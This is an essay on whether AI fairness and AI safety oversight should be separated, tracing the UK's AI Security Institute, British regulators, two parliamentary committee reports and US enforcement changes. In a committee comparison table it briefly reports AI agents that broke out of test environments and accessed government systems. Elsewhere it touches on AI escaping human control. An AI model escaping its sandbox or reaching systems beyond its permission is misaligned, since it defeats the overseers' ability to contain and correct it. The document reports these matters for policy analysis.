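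British ministers removed bias from AISI's work by announcement, because no statute defines the institute's tasks. A later minister could remove loss of control just as easily. On the day AISI was renamed, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on AI in public services.

The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, presents both as part of one plan for economic growth. The department that then housed AISI was therefore courting a company whose models AISI tested.

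*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that evaluators can manage financial conflicts of interest by disclosing them and stepping aside, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. A legal duty to publish or a fixed term for the director would probably protect an institute more directly than a narrow remit.

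### What the view predicts

If specialisation matters as much as its supporters think, institutes with narrow remits should recruit stronger technical teams than bodies with broad ones, and find dangerous capabilities sooner. If developers' trust depends on an institute being unable to penalise them, they should give AISI earlier and deeper access than they give the European Commission's AI Office, which has legal powers. If the AI Office gets equally good access, that would suggest compulsion works at least as well as trust.

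If the neutrality argument is right, narrow institutes should survive changes of government and keep publishing unwelcome findings. The American centre has so far survived a change of government but has not kept publishing such findings.

The British version of the case also implies that, after February 2025, the ethics regulators or another body should have taken over the work on bias that AISI gave up, with enough staff to test systems and enough money to bring cases. If AISI grew more capable but nobody took over that work, the arguments for specialisation could still be right, but Kyle's assurance that others were handling bias would be wrong.

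The American version can be tested by whether models become more accurate for everyone once developers stop making ideological adjustments. If they do, gaps like the one Smith found between varieties of English should stay level or shrink, but someone has to keep measuring them to find out.

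## The case for joining fairness and safety work

People who fear displacement and people who want narrow security institutes both treat fairness and safety as separate jobs. A third group thinks the jobs overlap so much that governments lose by separating them. They argue that biased rankings and dangerous instructions often have the same causes, that the same remedies reduce both, and that the same companies lobby against those remedies.

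### Shared causes and shared opponents

Harding and Kirk-Giannini give an example of fairness and safety problems that share a cause. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. A developer who learns to find and remove such text can reduce both problems. They also see some catastrophes as larger versions of familiar harms. AI that permanently deprived citizens of political power, for example, would extend the damage to democracy that researchers already study.

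Other harms don't fit this pattern. A model's hacking ability comes largely from the programming skill its developer wanted, so removing the relevant training text would also make it a worse programmer. An employer can create bias without a language model by training a simple scoring tool on its past hiring decisions.

Commercial pressure is a more general cause. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) finds that the fairness and safety camps both worry about competition between developers and weak accountability, and both think technology companies usually fail to take their responsibilities seriously.

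The argument that the two camps share opponents comes partly from the safety camp. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, a 2024 article by a self-described member of that camp, points out that technology companies spend far more on lobbying than AI safety groups do. It cites Corporate Europe Observatory's finding that industry and trade associations accounted for two-thirds of the meetings that members of the European Parliament held about AI in 2023. Gebru and Bender accuse companies of using catastrophe to distract from present harms, but the article also quotes an executive doing the reverse. Meta's Nick Clegg dismissed "speculative future risks" and wanted people to look at current problems instead.

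A shared opponent is a good reason for fairness and safety advocates to lobby together, but a much weaker reason to put fairness and safety work in one public body, since two separate organisations can support the same bill.

### Four ways to join the work

The least demanding proposal does not require anyone to change their mind. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrow the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle on a rule without settling on the reasons for it. For example, a campaigner worried about biased hiring and another worried about biological weapons can draft the same clause requiring independent tests of AI models without agreeing which danger is worse.

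Bristow and colleagues also recommend that governments organise the work in "holistic institutions", each with separate teams for different concerns. In Britain, such an institution could receive an unreleased model from its developer. One team could test whether the model can break into a network, while another sends it matched CVs with different names. The second test would give Britain the early warning of bias it now lacks.

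Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety to cover any harm from AI, so they conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They also want ethics and safety researchers to publish in the same places. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) likewise calls for shared venues and research programmes.

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) would keep the bodies separate and connect their findings. "Upstream" work examines what a general-purpose model can do, whatever its eventual use, while "downstream" work examines a product in its setting, because the dangers depend on the setting. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs a limit on the force it uses on frail residents. In a factory, maintenance staff need to be able to switch off the robot's autonomy before working on it.

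A model tester first identifies a general weakness, such as poor performance on inputs unlike the training data. Engineers then turn it into a specific question, for example whether a self-driving car that works in France would misread German road signs. If it would, they add controls and record their reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. McDermid and colleagues propose a safety case that also includes an ethics argument covering fairness, privacy and transparency.

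They would divide the regulators' work in a similar way. A shipping regulator would assess AI that plans voyages, using technical knowledge from a national AI body, and report back any problem that might affect other sectors. Under the same arrangement, the AI Security Institute (AISI) could warn the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) that a hiring model's scores change with an applicant's name. The EHRC could then ask employers who use that model for their selection rates, months before a pattern of rejections came to light.

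This extension to hiring is less certain than the engineering examples. McDermid and colleagues write mainly about physical hazards, and they say that linking model tests to particular uses needs further research. Whether a gap in selection rates is unlawful depends partly on the employer's justification, whereas a collision is a failure wherever it happens.

### How much the two research fields share

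In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) measured the overlap between AI ethics and AI safety research. They gathered 3,555 papers as rough samples of the two fields, with about half from each. They then used a language model to score each paper on two scales, giving it the full text of all but 19. "Engagement" measures how far a paper discusses the other field's positions, and "integration" measures how far it combines the other field's concerns with its own. The two scores place each paper in one of four modes.

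| Mode | Engagement | Integration | What the paper does | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Leaves the other field aside or mentions it in passing | 95.4% of the total |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | Places the other field's concerns beside its own without debating them | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | Works on a problem that matters to both fields | 59 |
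| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Rejects the other field's framing | 32 |

Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field (1.48 per cent against 0.34 per cent), but safety papers were more likely to bridge the two (2.14 per cent against 1.19 per cent). Three-quarters of ethics papers and 60 per cent of safety papers never referred to the other field.

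The boundaries between the modes are uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of the model's classifications, including every paper it had first placed in one of the three rarer modes. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and changed their own scores where they found the explanations convincing, so the higher figures do not come from independent judgements. They also left out "sociotechnical AI safety", a literature that brings social science into safety research, which probably lowered the count of bridging papers. Neither problem is likely to overturn a majority of 95 per cent.

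Researchers might ignore each other because their problems really are different. To examine this, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had the papers sorted by the risks and remedies they address. They highlight seven risks that appear in both fields:

- AI systems that nobody can explain
- wrongly specified requirements or capabilities
- unreliable benchmarks and results that others can't reproduce
- weak governance
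- secrecy about training data
- failures when conditions differ from those in training
- malicious use

AI fairness and AI safety research share five kinds of remedy. Both fields try to teach AI systems human values, protect them against attack and misuse, and improve how people work with them. Both also study the mathematics behind AI and develop ways to explain what a system is doing.

Ethics and safety researchers can do different work on the same topic, such as AI explainability. Ethics researchers often study whether an explanation lets a rejected applicant do something about the decision, while safety researchers want to understand a model's internal mechanisms so they can monitor and control it.

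The fields overlap most directly on the question of whose values an AI system should follow. About 31 per cent of bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, against 10 per cent of disengaged ones. The fields almost never overlap on engineering. None of the 59 bridging papers addresses robustness to attack, which 20 per cent of disengaged papers cover. This weakens the case for merging public bodies, because a safety institute's staff spend much of their time on that kind of technical work.

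Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest five subjects for joint research. The largest opportunity for joint work is to agree on what evaluations can prove. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmark developers never define what their benchmarks measure. Safety researchers have found that a tool meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true might only be detecting the word "not".

The second subject is conflict between safeguards. For example, methods that reduce toxic speech can bias a model against marginalised groups. The third is the release of models that anyone can download. Safety researchers mostly link this to misuse, while ethics researchers mostly link it to who controls AI. The fourth is the combined behaviour of many AI systems, which may fail at the same time if they share components. Only six of the papers that cover both ethics and safety discuss this.

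The last is public oversight of companies racing each other. Thirteen of the 38 bridging papers from the safety side discuss the knowledge and legal authority that such oversight needs, but only one of the 21 from the ethics side does. This is surprising because ethics regulators have legal authority, while most safety institutes lack it.

### Policies that both camps can support

*AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) offers Washington a more practical list of policies that could satisfy each camp for its own reasons. Whistleblower protection isn't on the list, but the same reasoning applies to it.

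| Policy | How it helps against present harms | How it helps against catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public technical expertise | A regulator can check a vendor's claims about a hiring tool | An institute can design cyber tests without the developer's guidance |
| Better measurement | Employers can compare the bias of rival tools | Officials can see whether a new model is more dangerous than the last |
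| Outside audits | Someone other than the employer compares selection rates | Someone other than the developer tests the safeguards |
| Incident reporting | Scattered complaints about one tool reveal a pattern | A near miss at one company warns the others |
| Disclosure of training data and internal tests | Regulators can see which groups the data leave out | Governments learn of dangerous abilities earlier |
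| Clear liability | A rejected applicant knows whom to sue | A developer has a financial reason to prevent large-scale damage |
| Whistleblower protection | An employee can reveal a bias audit that managers ignored | An employee can reveal a hacking test that managers concealed |

Arnold and Toner explain how some of these measures could work. Federal agencies could require certification by outside auditors for at least some of the AI systems they buy. A public board could supervise the auditors, as one already does for auditors of listed companies. Arnold and Toner also want a public, government-funded register of AI incidents with investigative powers, similar to the system in aviation. They expect serious opposition to the register and think joint support would be especially important there.

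Most of these policies give governments information or the skill to use it. They do not specify what a government should do once it knows a model is biased or dangerous, which is partly why people with different priorities can all support them.

### Objections

Supporters of a narrow remit fear that a merged body would neglect rare risks to deal with urgent complaints. The reverse happened when ministers dropped bias from AISI's work. Separate teams with protected budgets would help, but only as long as ministers kept those budgets protected.

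Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that in a unified field, work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work. They suspect that it wouldn't come first, so their definition is less neutral in practice than it sounds.

Ranking projects in this way also requires probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose a project would cut the risk of an attack that kills 100,000 people by a hundredth. If the attack has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, the project saves 20 lives a year on average. If the chance is 0.02 per cent, it saves one life every five years, and a project on wrongly refused benefits might do more good. A merged body would argue about these probabilities every time it set a budget.

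Shared words can also hide opposed priorities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers treat governance mainly as a way to hold someone liable, while safety papers treat it mainly as a way to keep systems technically reliable. "Safety" causes a similar problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define it broadly but still exclude much work on accountability, because that work mainly seeks justice for people AI has already harmed. A body that used their definition would have little reason to support an Uber Eats driver's claim, unless the case also prevented future errors.

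Alliances may dissolve when legislators have to choose between the two agendas in a bill. Stix and Maas accept that agreement without shared reasons can be brittle and may only be a stopgap. They name no bill that has split the two camps, so this objection is still a prediction, but the choice of threshold in an incident-reporting law shows how a split could occur. Counting only deaths or very large losses would exclude every rejected applicant, while if every complaint counts, officials may miss a near catastrophe among thousands of minor reports. Legislators could set two thresholds, although companies would then have more to report. The EU's AI Act suggests that compromise is possible, since it covers both agendas and, according to Transformer, had support from both communities.

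Drafting will not settle the underlying disagreement, however. Bristow and colleagues trace much of it to the risk that AI will escape human control, which one camp takes seriously and the other considers negligible. Someone who thinks the chance is close to zero will see spending to prevent it as a waste, whichever office the money goes through. Some critics therefore reject bridging altogether. Bristow and colleagues believe these critics are a minority, but cite no survey to support this.

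### Where the three views part

The three views disagree on four questions that evidence could help settle, one of which is whether dividing the work leaves gaps. Those who fear displacement say people harmed by AI already go without a remedy. Supporters of integration add that warnings get lost between the body that tests a model and the body that can act on its use. Supporters of a narrow remit expect other bodies to cover whatever the institute leaves out, so their case depends on those bodies having enough powers and staff.

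Fairness and safety work may draw money and staff from the same pool, in which case hiring a cyber specialist for AISI may leave the EHRC with one fewer investigator. The pools may instead be separate, if the specialist would otherwise have worked for an AI company and the Treasury would never have given the money to a regulator. In either case, joining the two kinds of work is attractive if the same spending on expertise and measurement serves both agendas.

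Views also differ on whether attention to one kind of harm takes attention from the other. Loi and colleagues think that talk of superintelligence draws concern away from people whom AI harms now. Arnold and Toner hope that the two kinds of concern can together strengthen demand for regulation. Supporters of a narrow remit worry that a political fight over bias could cause security work to lose support.

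Finally, they disagree about whether methods transfer. If testers can adapt a hacking evaluation to measure bias in hiring, one team could do both jobs for little more than the cost of doing one. But if the two tests need different data, skills and standards of proof, a merged body would still need two teams, and governments could get most of the benefit by requiring separate bodies to share their findings.

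## How the United Kingdom divides the work

No Act of Parliament sets out how Britain's existing regulators and AISI should work together. Three of the regulators explained their powers to MPs and peers in February 2026, and two parliamentary committees recommended changes later that year. Their testimony and recommendations show fairly precisely which harms the arrangement covers and which it misses.

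### From social harms to security

*AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, reports that the British government took AI safety to mean preventing and reducing harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. That definition covers both hiring software that marks women down and a chatbot that helps a terrorist. When Rishi Sunak's government opened the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the institute's remit was similarly broad and included social harms such as bias and misinformation.

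In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for legislation, the newly elected Labour government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful AI models. Ministers later told MPs that they would give the institute a basis in law and consult on binding rules for those developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Such a law might not have let the institute demand models from companies, since the stated aim was to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, but it could have specified the institute's tasks.

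Because no such Act was in place, Kyle could drop bias from those tasks when he renamed the institute in February 2025. He told MPs that the new name reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

The promised bill did not appear. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give the AI Security Institute (AISI) statutory powers. Feryal Clark, then a minister, replied that expert regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use. This doesn't really answer the question, because AISI tests many models before anyone uses them. Three months later Baroness Lloyd, speaking for the government in the House of Lords, listed AISI's subjects as cyber, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. "Security" therefore still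 included AI that escapes human control without anyone misusing it.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) used to describe itself as a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and that department disappeared in his reorganisation. AISI is now in the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, works in both the Cabinet Office and the new business department, and attends Cabinet. AISI has thus gained access to the most senior ministers but still has no legal powers, whereas the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) has strong statutory powers but no seat near the centre of government.

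### What each regulator can act on

On 4 February 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned the EHRC, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and Ofcom together. The EHRC and the ICO cover the whole economy, while Ofcom covers particular sectors, such as broadcasting, post and online services. The table shows what each body's witnesses said it could do about five problems.

| Problem | Who can act | Where the powers stop |
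|---|---|---|
| Biased training data | The EHRC, if a system's results look discriminatory; the ICO, if the data are personal | Neither routinely inspects models before release |
| Biased outcomes | The EHRC, against employers and service providers; the ICO, over unfair use of personal data | Discrimination law does not cover errors that fall equally on every group |
| Harmful chatbots | Ofcom, if the chatbot is part of a service under the Online Safety Act; the ICO, over personal data | Some chatbots fall outside Ofcom's remit |
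| Misinformation | Ofcom, if the content is criminal or comes within the Act's definition of harm to children | No regulator covers legal misinformation aimed at adults |
| Release of a new product | Companies must consult the ICO about high-risk uses of personal data | None of the three can refuse approval |

The regulators overlap most on training data. Stephenson of the EHRC said that if a system's results look discriminatory, her staff can demand the data behind it. Malcolm of the ICO said that his office's new power to order technical reports would let it "look under the hood" of a model. The EHRC would usually start from a pattern of rejections, whereas the ICO could start earlier, because its remit runs from the training of a model to the app on somebody's phone.

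The ICO's reach is wide, but the law is sometimes hard to apply to AI. For example, people can ask an organisation to delete their personal data, but a developer cannot simply remove one person from a trained model. Malcolm said the regulator then has to decide which filters or blocks would be enough to honour the right. He also accepted that there were "open questions" about regulating the general-purpose models that other products depend on, because his office's powers concern personal data rather than models as such.

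Ofcom's remit depends on the type of service. The Online Safety Act covers platforms where users share content with one another, search services and pornography providers. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom said that chatbots and image generators included new activities that did not fall squarely within the Act. At the time, Ofcom was investigating the social network X over its chatbot Grok, partly over whether X had taken proper account of people's privacy. The ICO was working on the same matter. If a company offered a similar image generator on its own website, where users could not share the results, Ofcom might have a weaker case, though the images could do just as much damage.

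At the hearing, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, asked whether anyone in Britain regulates software that infers people's emotions from their faces or bodies. He asked about AI agents at the same time, and Malcolm answered only that part before the chair moved on. Data protection law would apply to at least some emotion-inferring software, but the committee later recommended banning the practice.

### A driver, and parents who had not left the country

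Facial recognition software locked an Uber Eats driver out of work, and he did not know whom to ask to fix the problem, short of going to court. Stephenson said the software was worse at recognising black faces. The EHRC backed the driver's case and had the right powers for it, since the Equality Act 2010 binds private companies as well as public bodies. The case was also relatively easy to identify because the driver, unlike most rejected job applicants, knew that software had shut him out.

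AISI probably would not have caught the fault, because it tests frontier models, and a tool that compares a driver's face with a stored photograph is usually a much narrower system. Extending AISI's work to bias would therefore help with hiring software built on a large language model but do little for this driver.

The child benefit errors are harder to assign to a regulator. HMRC, the British tax authority, used AI to look for parents who had moved abroad but were still claiming the benefit. Stephenson said the person had not permanently left in 63 per cent of those cases. Some might have flown out and returned across the land border between Ireland and Northern Ireland, and others had never taken their flight. The errors came largely from the travel data, so a more capable model given the same records could have made the same mistakes.

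Suppose HMRC flags 1,000 parents with this system. At the rate Stephenson gave, 630 of them would still be entitled to live and claim in Britain, and each would have to prove it. Discrimination law offers them little protection if the errors fall evenly across sexes and ethnic groups, but it might offer more if they fall mainly on families with ties to Ireland. The ICO could ask whether HMRC's data were accurate enough for the purpose, and the Human Rights Act binds HMRC because it is a public body. So the parents have legal protection, but no regulator deals mainly with the benefits system.

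Stephenson contrasted social security with healthcare, which has its own regulators. The EHRC can work through those regulators, which know how hospitals operate. It has no such partner in social security, and thought that extra regulation or support might be needed there. Social security mainly lacks a body with the time and knowledge to check a system before it sends out letters, rather than a law. Stephenson said repeatedly that the EHRC lacked capacity more than powers.

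### Cooperation without a formal link to AISI

Regulators coordinate mainly through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), whose members are the ICO, Ofcom, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority. They share expertise and advise companies that face several sets of rules, and they recently gathered evidence on AI agents together. They also work in pairs, as the ICO and Ofcom did on Grok and on checking users' ages online.

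The EHRC is not a member of the DRCF. Breeze said that Ofcom talks to the EHRC and that the DRCF had run a one-off project on fairness in AI. He thought four members was about right, partly because a larger group is harder to coordinate. That worry is reasonable, but limiting the group to four leaves the main equality regulator and most other British regulators with a stake in AI outside the main forum.

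Sobel asked about the DRCF's relationship with AISI. Malcolm called it strong and mentioned regular conversations about the training and effects of models. Breeze added that Ofcom also deals with AISI directly, mostly through its "societal harms unit". These contacts are useful to Ofcom because, as he put it, "we do not have powers into that upstream layer". His answer suggests that, a year after the renaming, AISI still did some work on social effects that a regulator of online content found relevant.

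Neither man mentioned a formal agreement requiring AISI to pass its findings to a regulator, or a regulator to respond to them. If AISI's testers noticed bias in an unreleased model, they could tell the EHRC, but the arrangements the witnesses described would not require it. The testers might hesitate if the developer had shared the model in confidence. The EHRC could ask AISI for documents once it had opened an inquiry, but it would first need a reason to look at that model.

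Regulators can also get early information through a "sandbox", such as the one the ICO runs, in which companies develop products with its advice before a full launch. It covers only data protection, and companies have complained that they want answers from every relevant regulator at once. Malcolm supported work on sandboxes that several regulators would run together. If the EHRC took part, a joint sandbox could test a hiring tool for bias before an employer bought it. But participation would presumably be voluntary, so a firm that expected bad results could stay away.

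### Two committees, two starting points

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, published its report on 14 September 2026 after an inquiry of more than a year. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which consists of MPs, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. It had begun its inquiry only in October, when it heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. AI company representatives spoke next, followed by AISI and government officials, according to the committee's announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

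| | Joint Committee on Human Rights | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Harms it starts from | Discrimination, loss of privacy and lack of a remedy | Misuse, cyberattacks and loss of human control |
| Examples | Sexualised deepfakes, biased profiling of prisoners, unjustified discipline of workers | AI agents that broke out of test environments and accessed government systems |
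| Main legal proposal | A broad AI bill that covers developers and users | Several kinds of law, including a duty on developers to prevent harm |
| Regulator | A single independent AI regulator | Stronger public powers; the report's summary names no new regulator |
| AISI | A voluntary body without statutory power, which the report discusses separately from the new regulator | A centre of expertise to protect and strengthen, but "not a regulator" |

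The Joint Committee on Human Rights was especially concerned about who bears responsibility. It found that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. For example, an employer who buys a ranking tool may have no access to its training data but is still responsible for the results. The committee wants legal duties at every stage, from design to use, with heavier duties for riskier systems and for companies with more influence over the risk.

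In its summary for the public, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee proposes one central regulator that would take people's concerns about AI, monitor harms, write codes of practice and punish companies that broke the rules. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone supplied or used them, which would reverse the present position.

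The committee also went well beyond present harms. It wants to ban AI that manipulates people subliminally or infers their emotions. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ban would extend to very powerful AI that risks widespread and very serious harm, including through "the capacity to evade effective human control". The committee began with discrimination and privacy, but it proposed a firmer rule on superintelligence than most safety institutes have suggested. It gave human rights as the reason, which makes some sense, since people whom an AI system kills or permanently disempowers lose all their other rights too.

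The business committee started from safety but also took up rights. It identified ten gaps in British law. Several concern work that AISI now does by invitation, such as testing models before release and independently checking developers' safety claims. Others concern what happens after a test, since the law provides no power to halt a release and does not require incident reports. The list also includes weak liability and redress, and the committee wants a framework of digital rights with protections and remedies. That framework could help a rejected applicant if Parliament applied it to all AI rather than only to frontier models.

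In Stephenson's examples, the human rights committee's bill would probably make HMRC tell parents that it was using AI and explain why, and the driver would have one place to complain. Compulsory access to frontier models would not help the parents or the driver. If AISI discovered that an unreleased model could break into hospital networks, the business committee's proposed power to stop a release would apply directly. The human rights committee's proposed approval system might also cover that danger, but only if the regulator counted hacking as a sufficiently high risk to human rights.

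### Whether one regulator could serve both

At the February hearing Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, compared AI to medicines. Both can do great good and serious damage, she argued, and nobody would do without a medicines regulator. Breeze replied that it depends on whether AI is more like a drug or more like electricity, whose effects governments usually leave to regulators in each sector.

The comparison with medicines works better for some risks than others. A regulator normally approves a drug for a stated use, but a developer may release a language model long before an employer decides to use it to rank job applicants. A single regulator would need to check the model before release and risky uses of it later. The human rights committee's proposal allows both, since it would require approval to supply high-risk systems and to use them.

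These checks would involve very different numbers of companies. Only a few developers make frontier models, and a small technical team could know all of them well, whereas many thousands of employers use software in recruitment. A regulator can oversee a large number of organisations, as Ofcom already does with an estimated 150,000 online services, but Ofcom supervises them and punishes breaches rather than approving each one in advance. Approving every hiring tool in advance would take far more staff, unless the regulator approved common tools once and then relied on employers to monitor the results.

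Creating a new body would also mean deciding which powers the existing regulators keep. If Parliament left them to enforce the Equality Act and data protection law, an employer could have to explain the same tool to three regulators instead of two. If it moved those powers, the new regulator would take on AI discrimination cases while the EHRC kept other discrimination cases, and an employer's lawyers could dispute whether a spreadsheet formula counted as AI. Breeze said that Ofcom would want any coordinating body to delegate to it matters within its expertise. Stephenson wanted the government to fund existing regulators properly first, and to pay for them to work together.

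The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes making AISI independent of ministers while keeping it a technical body without regulatory powers. The think tank fears that becoming a regulator would threaten AISI's role as a trusted source of expertise. Independence would protect AISI from sudden changes of remit better than its present position does, but the proposal would not fully preserve developers' trust. If a regulator could block a release because of AISI's tests, a developer would have reason to be guarded with AISI's staff even though AISI did not make the decision.

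One regulator could probably hold the powers over developers that both committees want, with AISI testing models for it. It could also give people like the driver a single place to complain. It is much less likely to replace the EHRC, the ICO and Ofcom, because most harmful uses of AI happen in workplaces, public offices and online services that those bodies already know. Britain would still divide the work, but one body would be responsible for passing warnings from the people who test a model to the people who can act on its use.

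### The government's answer so far

Before the change of prime minister, the government defended the existing division of work. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked what ethical safeguards it planned for AI. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that data protection, competition, equality and online safety rules already applied, and that AISI's work complemented them. Narayan thus included AISI in an answer about ethics a year after its remit had stopped covering bias.

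After the human rights committee reported, Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, asked Narayan about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that the "overriding priority" was the safety and security of the British people, and that the government was still considering the full range of possible interventions. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far new rules should go and which risks they should address.

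The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote directly to Burnham on 29 November. The next day he read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of Commons committees question the prime minister. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham then proposed four principles: human control at every level, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent checks on how they manage those risks, and the use of AI for good. Byrne told him that these principles echoed a report Byrne's committee had published 12 days earlier.

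None of the four principles mentions discrimination, privacy or a remedy for people harmed by AI. Independent checks could include tests for bias, and openness could include telling people when software has judged them, but Burnham explained both in terms of what developers know about the dangers of their models. He intends to build international agreement around the principles during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Dedicated British legislation would follow, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

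On 1 December the leaders of ten organisations, including Big Brother Watch, Privacy International, JUSTICE and Action for Race Equality, wrote to Burnham about the other committee's report. The government's reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights had been due on 14 November and had not appeared. In the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), the signatories said they feared this might reflect an approach that "systematically overlooks the human rights implications of AI technologies". They asked for a bill that would:

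- place duties on companies and public bodies from the design of AI to its use
- ban AI that is fundamentally incompatible with human rights
- create an independent regulator with enough power and money
- ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Britain has signed
- contain no exemptions that weaken the protection of rights

Ratifying the convention might change less than the signatories hope. The three regulators told the human rights committee in February that they understood the convention to bring existing standards together and add little or nothing to their powers. A ban on exemptions could matter more, especially if ministers wanted to exclude policing or national security from the bill.

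The timing supports the weak form of the displacement complaint, that governments put safety work first while present harms remain neglected. The prime minister relayed a warning from AISI to Parliament within a day, while a report on discrimination and redress had waited 11 weeks for a reply. The timing is poor evidence for the strong form, because Burnham's decision to seek international agreement first also leaves AISI without the statutory access to models that the business committee wanted, and the signatories did not ask him to do less about catastrophic risk.

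## How the United States divides the work

In 2023 and 2024 the American government expanded both AI ethics regulation and AI safety testing. Since January 2025 it has cut back enforcement against discriminatory software, and its testing centre has lost two directors and stopped publishing most of its findings. Several states have passed their own laws on both subjects, and federal politicians are trying to override some of those laws.

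### The arrangement of 2023 and 2024

The United States has no general equality regulator like the EHRC, so several federal bodies share the work. In April 2023, four of them issued a joint statement promising to apply existing law to automated systems. Of the four, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces discrimination law at work, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) oversees lenders, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division can sue over discrimination in areas such as housing and lending.

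In August 2023 iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, agreed to pay $365,000 after the EEOC accused it of using software that automatically rejected female job applicants aged 55 or over and male applicants aged 60 or over. That December the FTC moved to ban Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, from using facial recognition for five years. The FTC said the system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

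NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department, worked on both AI ethics and AI safety. It measures how technologies perform and writes voluntary guidance, but it cannot punish anyone. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, lists fairness, safety, security and privacy among the features of trustworthy AI. An employer who followed the framework would work out whom a ranking tool affects, test the results for bias, act on the findings and decide in advance who is responsible for each step.

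NIST's other role began later in 2023, when President Biden's executive order on AI led to the US AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk describes the institute's mission as leading federal work on AI safety and trust, including the evaluation of advanced models. NIST also reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers.

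NIST therefore had both a method for managing bias and early access to unreleased models, a combination that Britain lacks today, but NIST made little use of it. The institute's first joint tests with its British counterpart, published in late 2024, covered the models' abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, but not bias.

### Fairness enforcement since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, an executive order that made it federal policy to end the use of disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. The order directed agencies to give low priority to cases that rely on it and to review those already open.

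AI discrimination cases depend heavily on disparate impact, because when a model picks up bias from past hiring decisions, investigators have its results but no evidence of intent. The iTutorGroup case was unusual because the EEOC said the company had programmed age limits into its software.

Suppose an employer's tool selects 50 of 100 male applicants for interview and 30 of 100 female applicants, so the women's selection rate is 60 per cent of the men's. Federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that treats a ratio below 80 per cent as a sign of disparate impact. In May 2023 the EEOC published guidance on applying the rule to software. It took its AI guidance offline in January 2025. In September 2025 it told staff to close workers' complaints that rested on disparate impact alone, according to an internal memo obtained by the Associated Press.

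| Agency | What changed | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| EEOC | Withdrew its AI guidance and told staff to close disparate impact complaints | Pursue employers whose software discriminates on purpose |
| Justice Department | Removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money (December 2025) and went to court against Colorado's AI law | Sue over intentional discrimination |
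| CFPB | Proposed to remove disparate impact from its fair lending rules (November 2025) | Make lenders give reasons for refusing credit, including when software decides |
| FTC | Cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service (December 2025), and proposed to treat laws like Colorado's as partly invalid (July 2026) | Act against false claims about AI products |

The Justice Department's position changed most sharply. In January 2023 it supported tenants who were suing the company SafeRent over screening scores that they said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic renters. Three years later it opposed a state law written to prevent that sort of harm.

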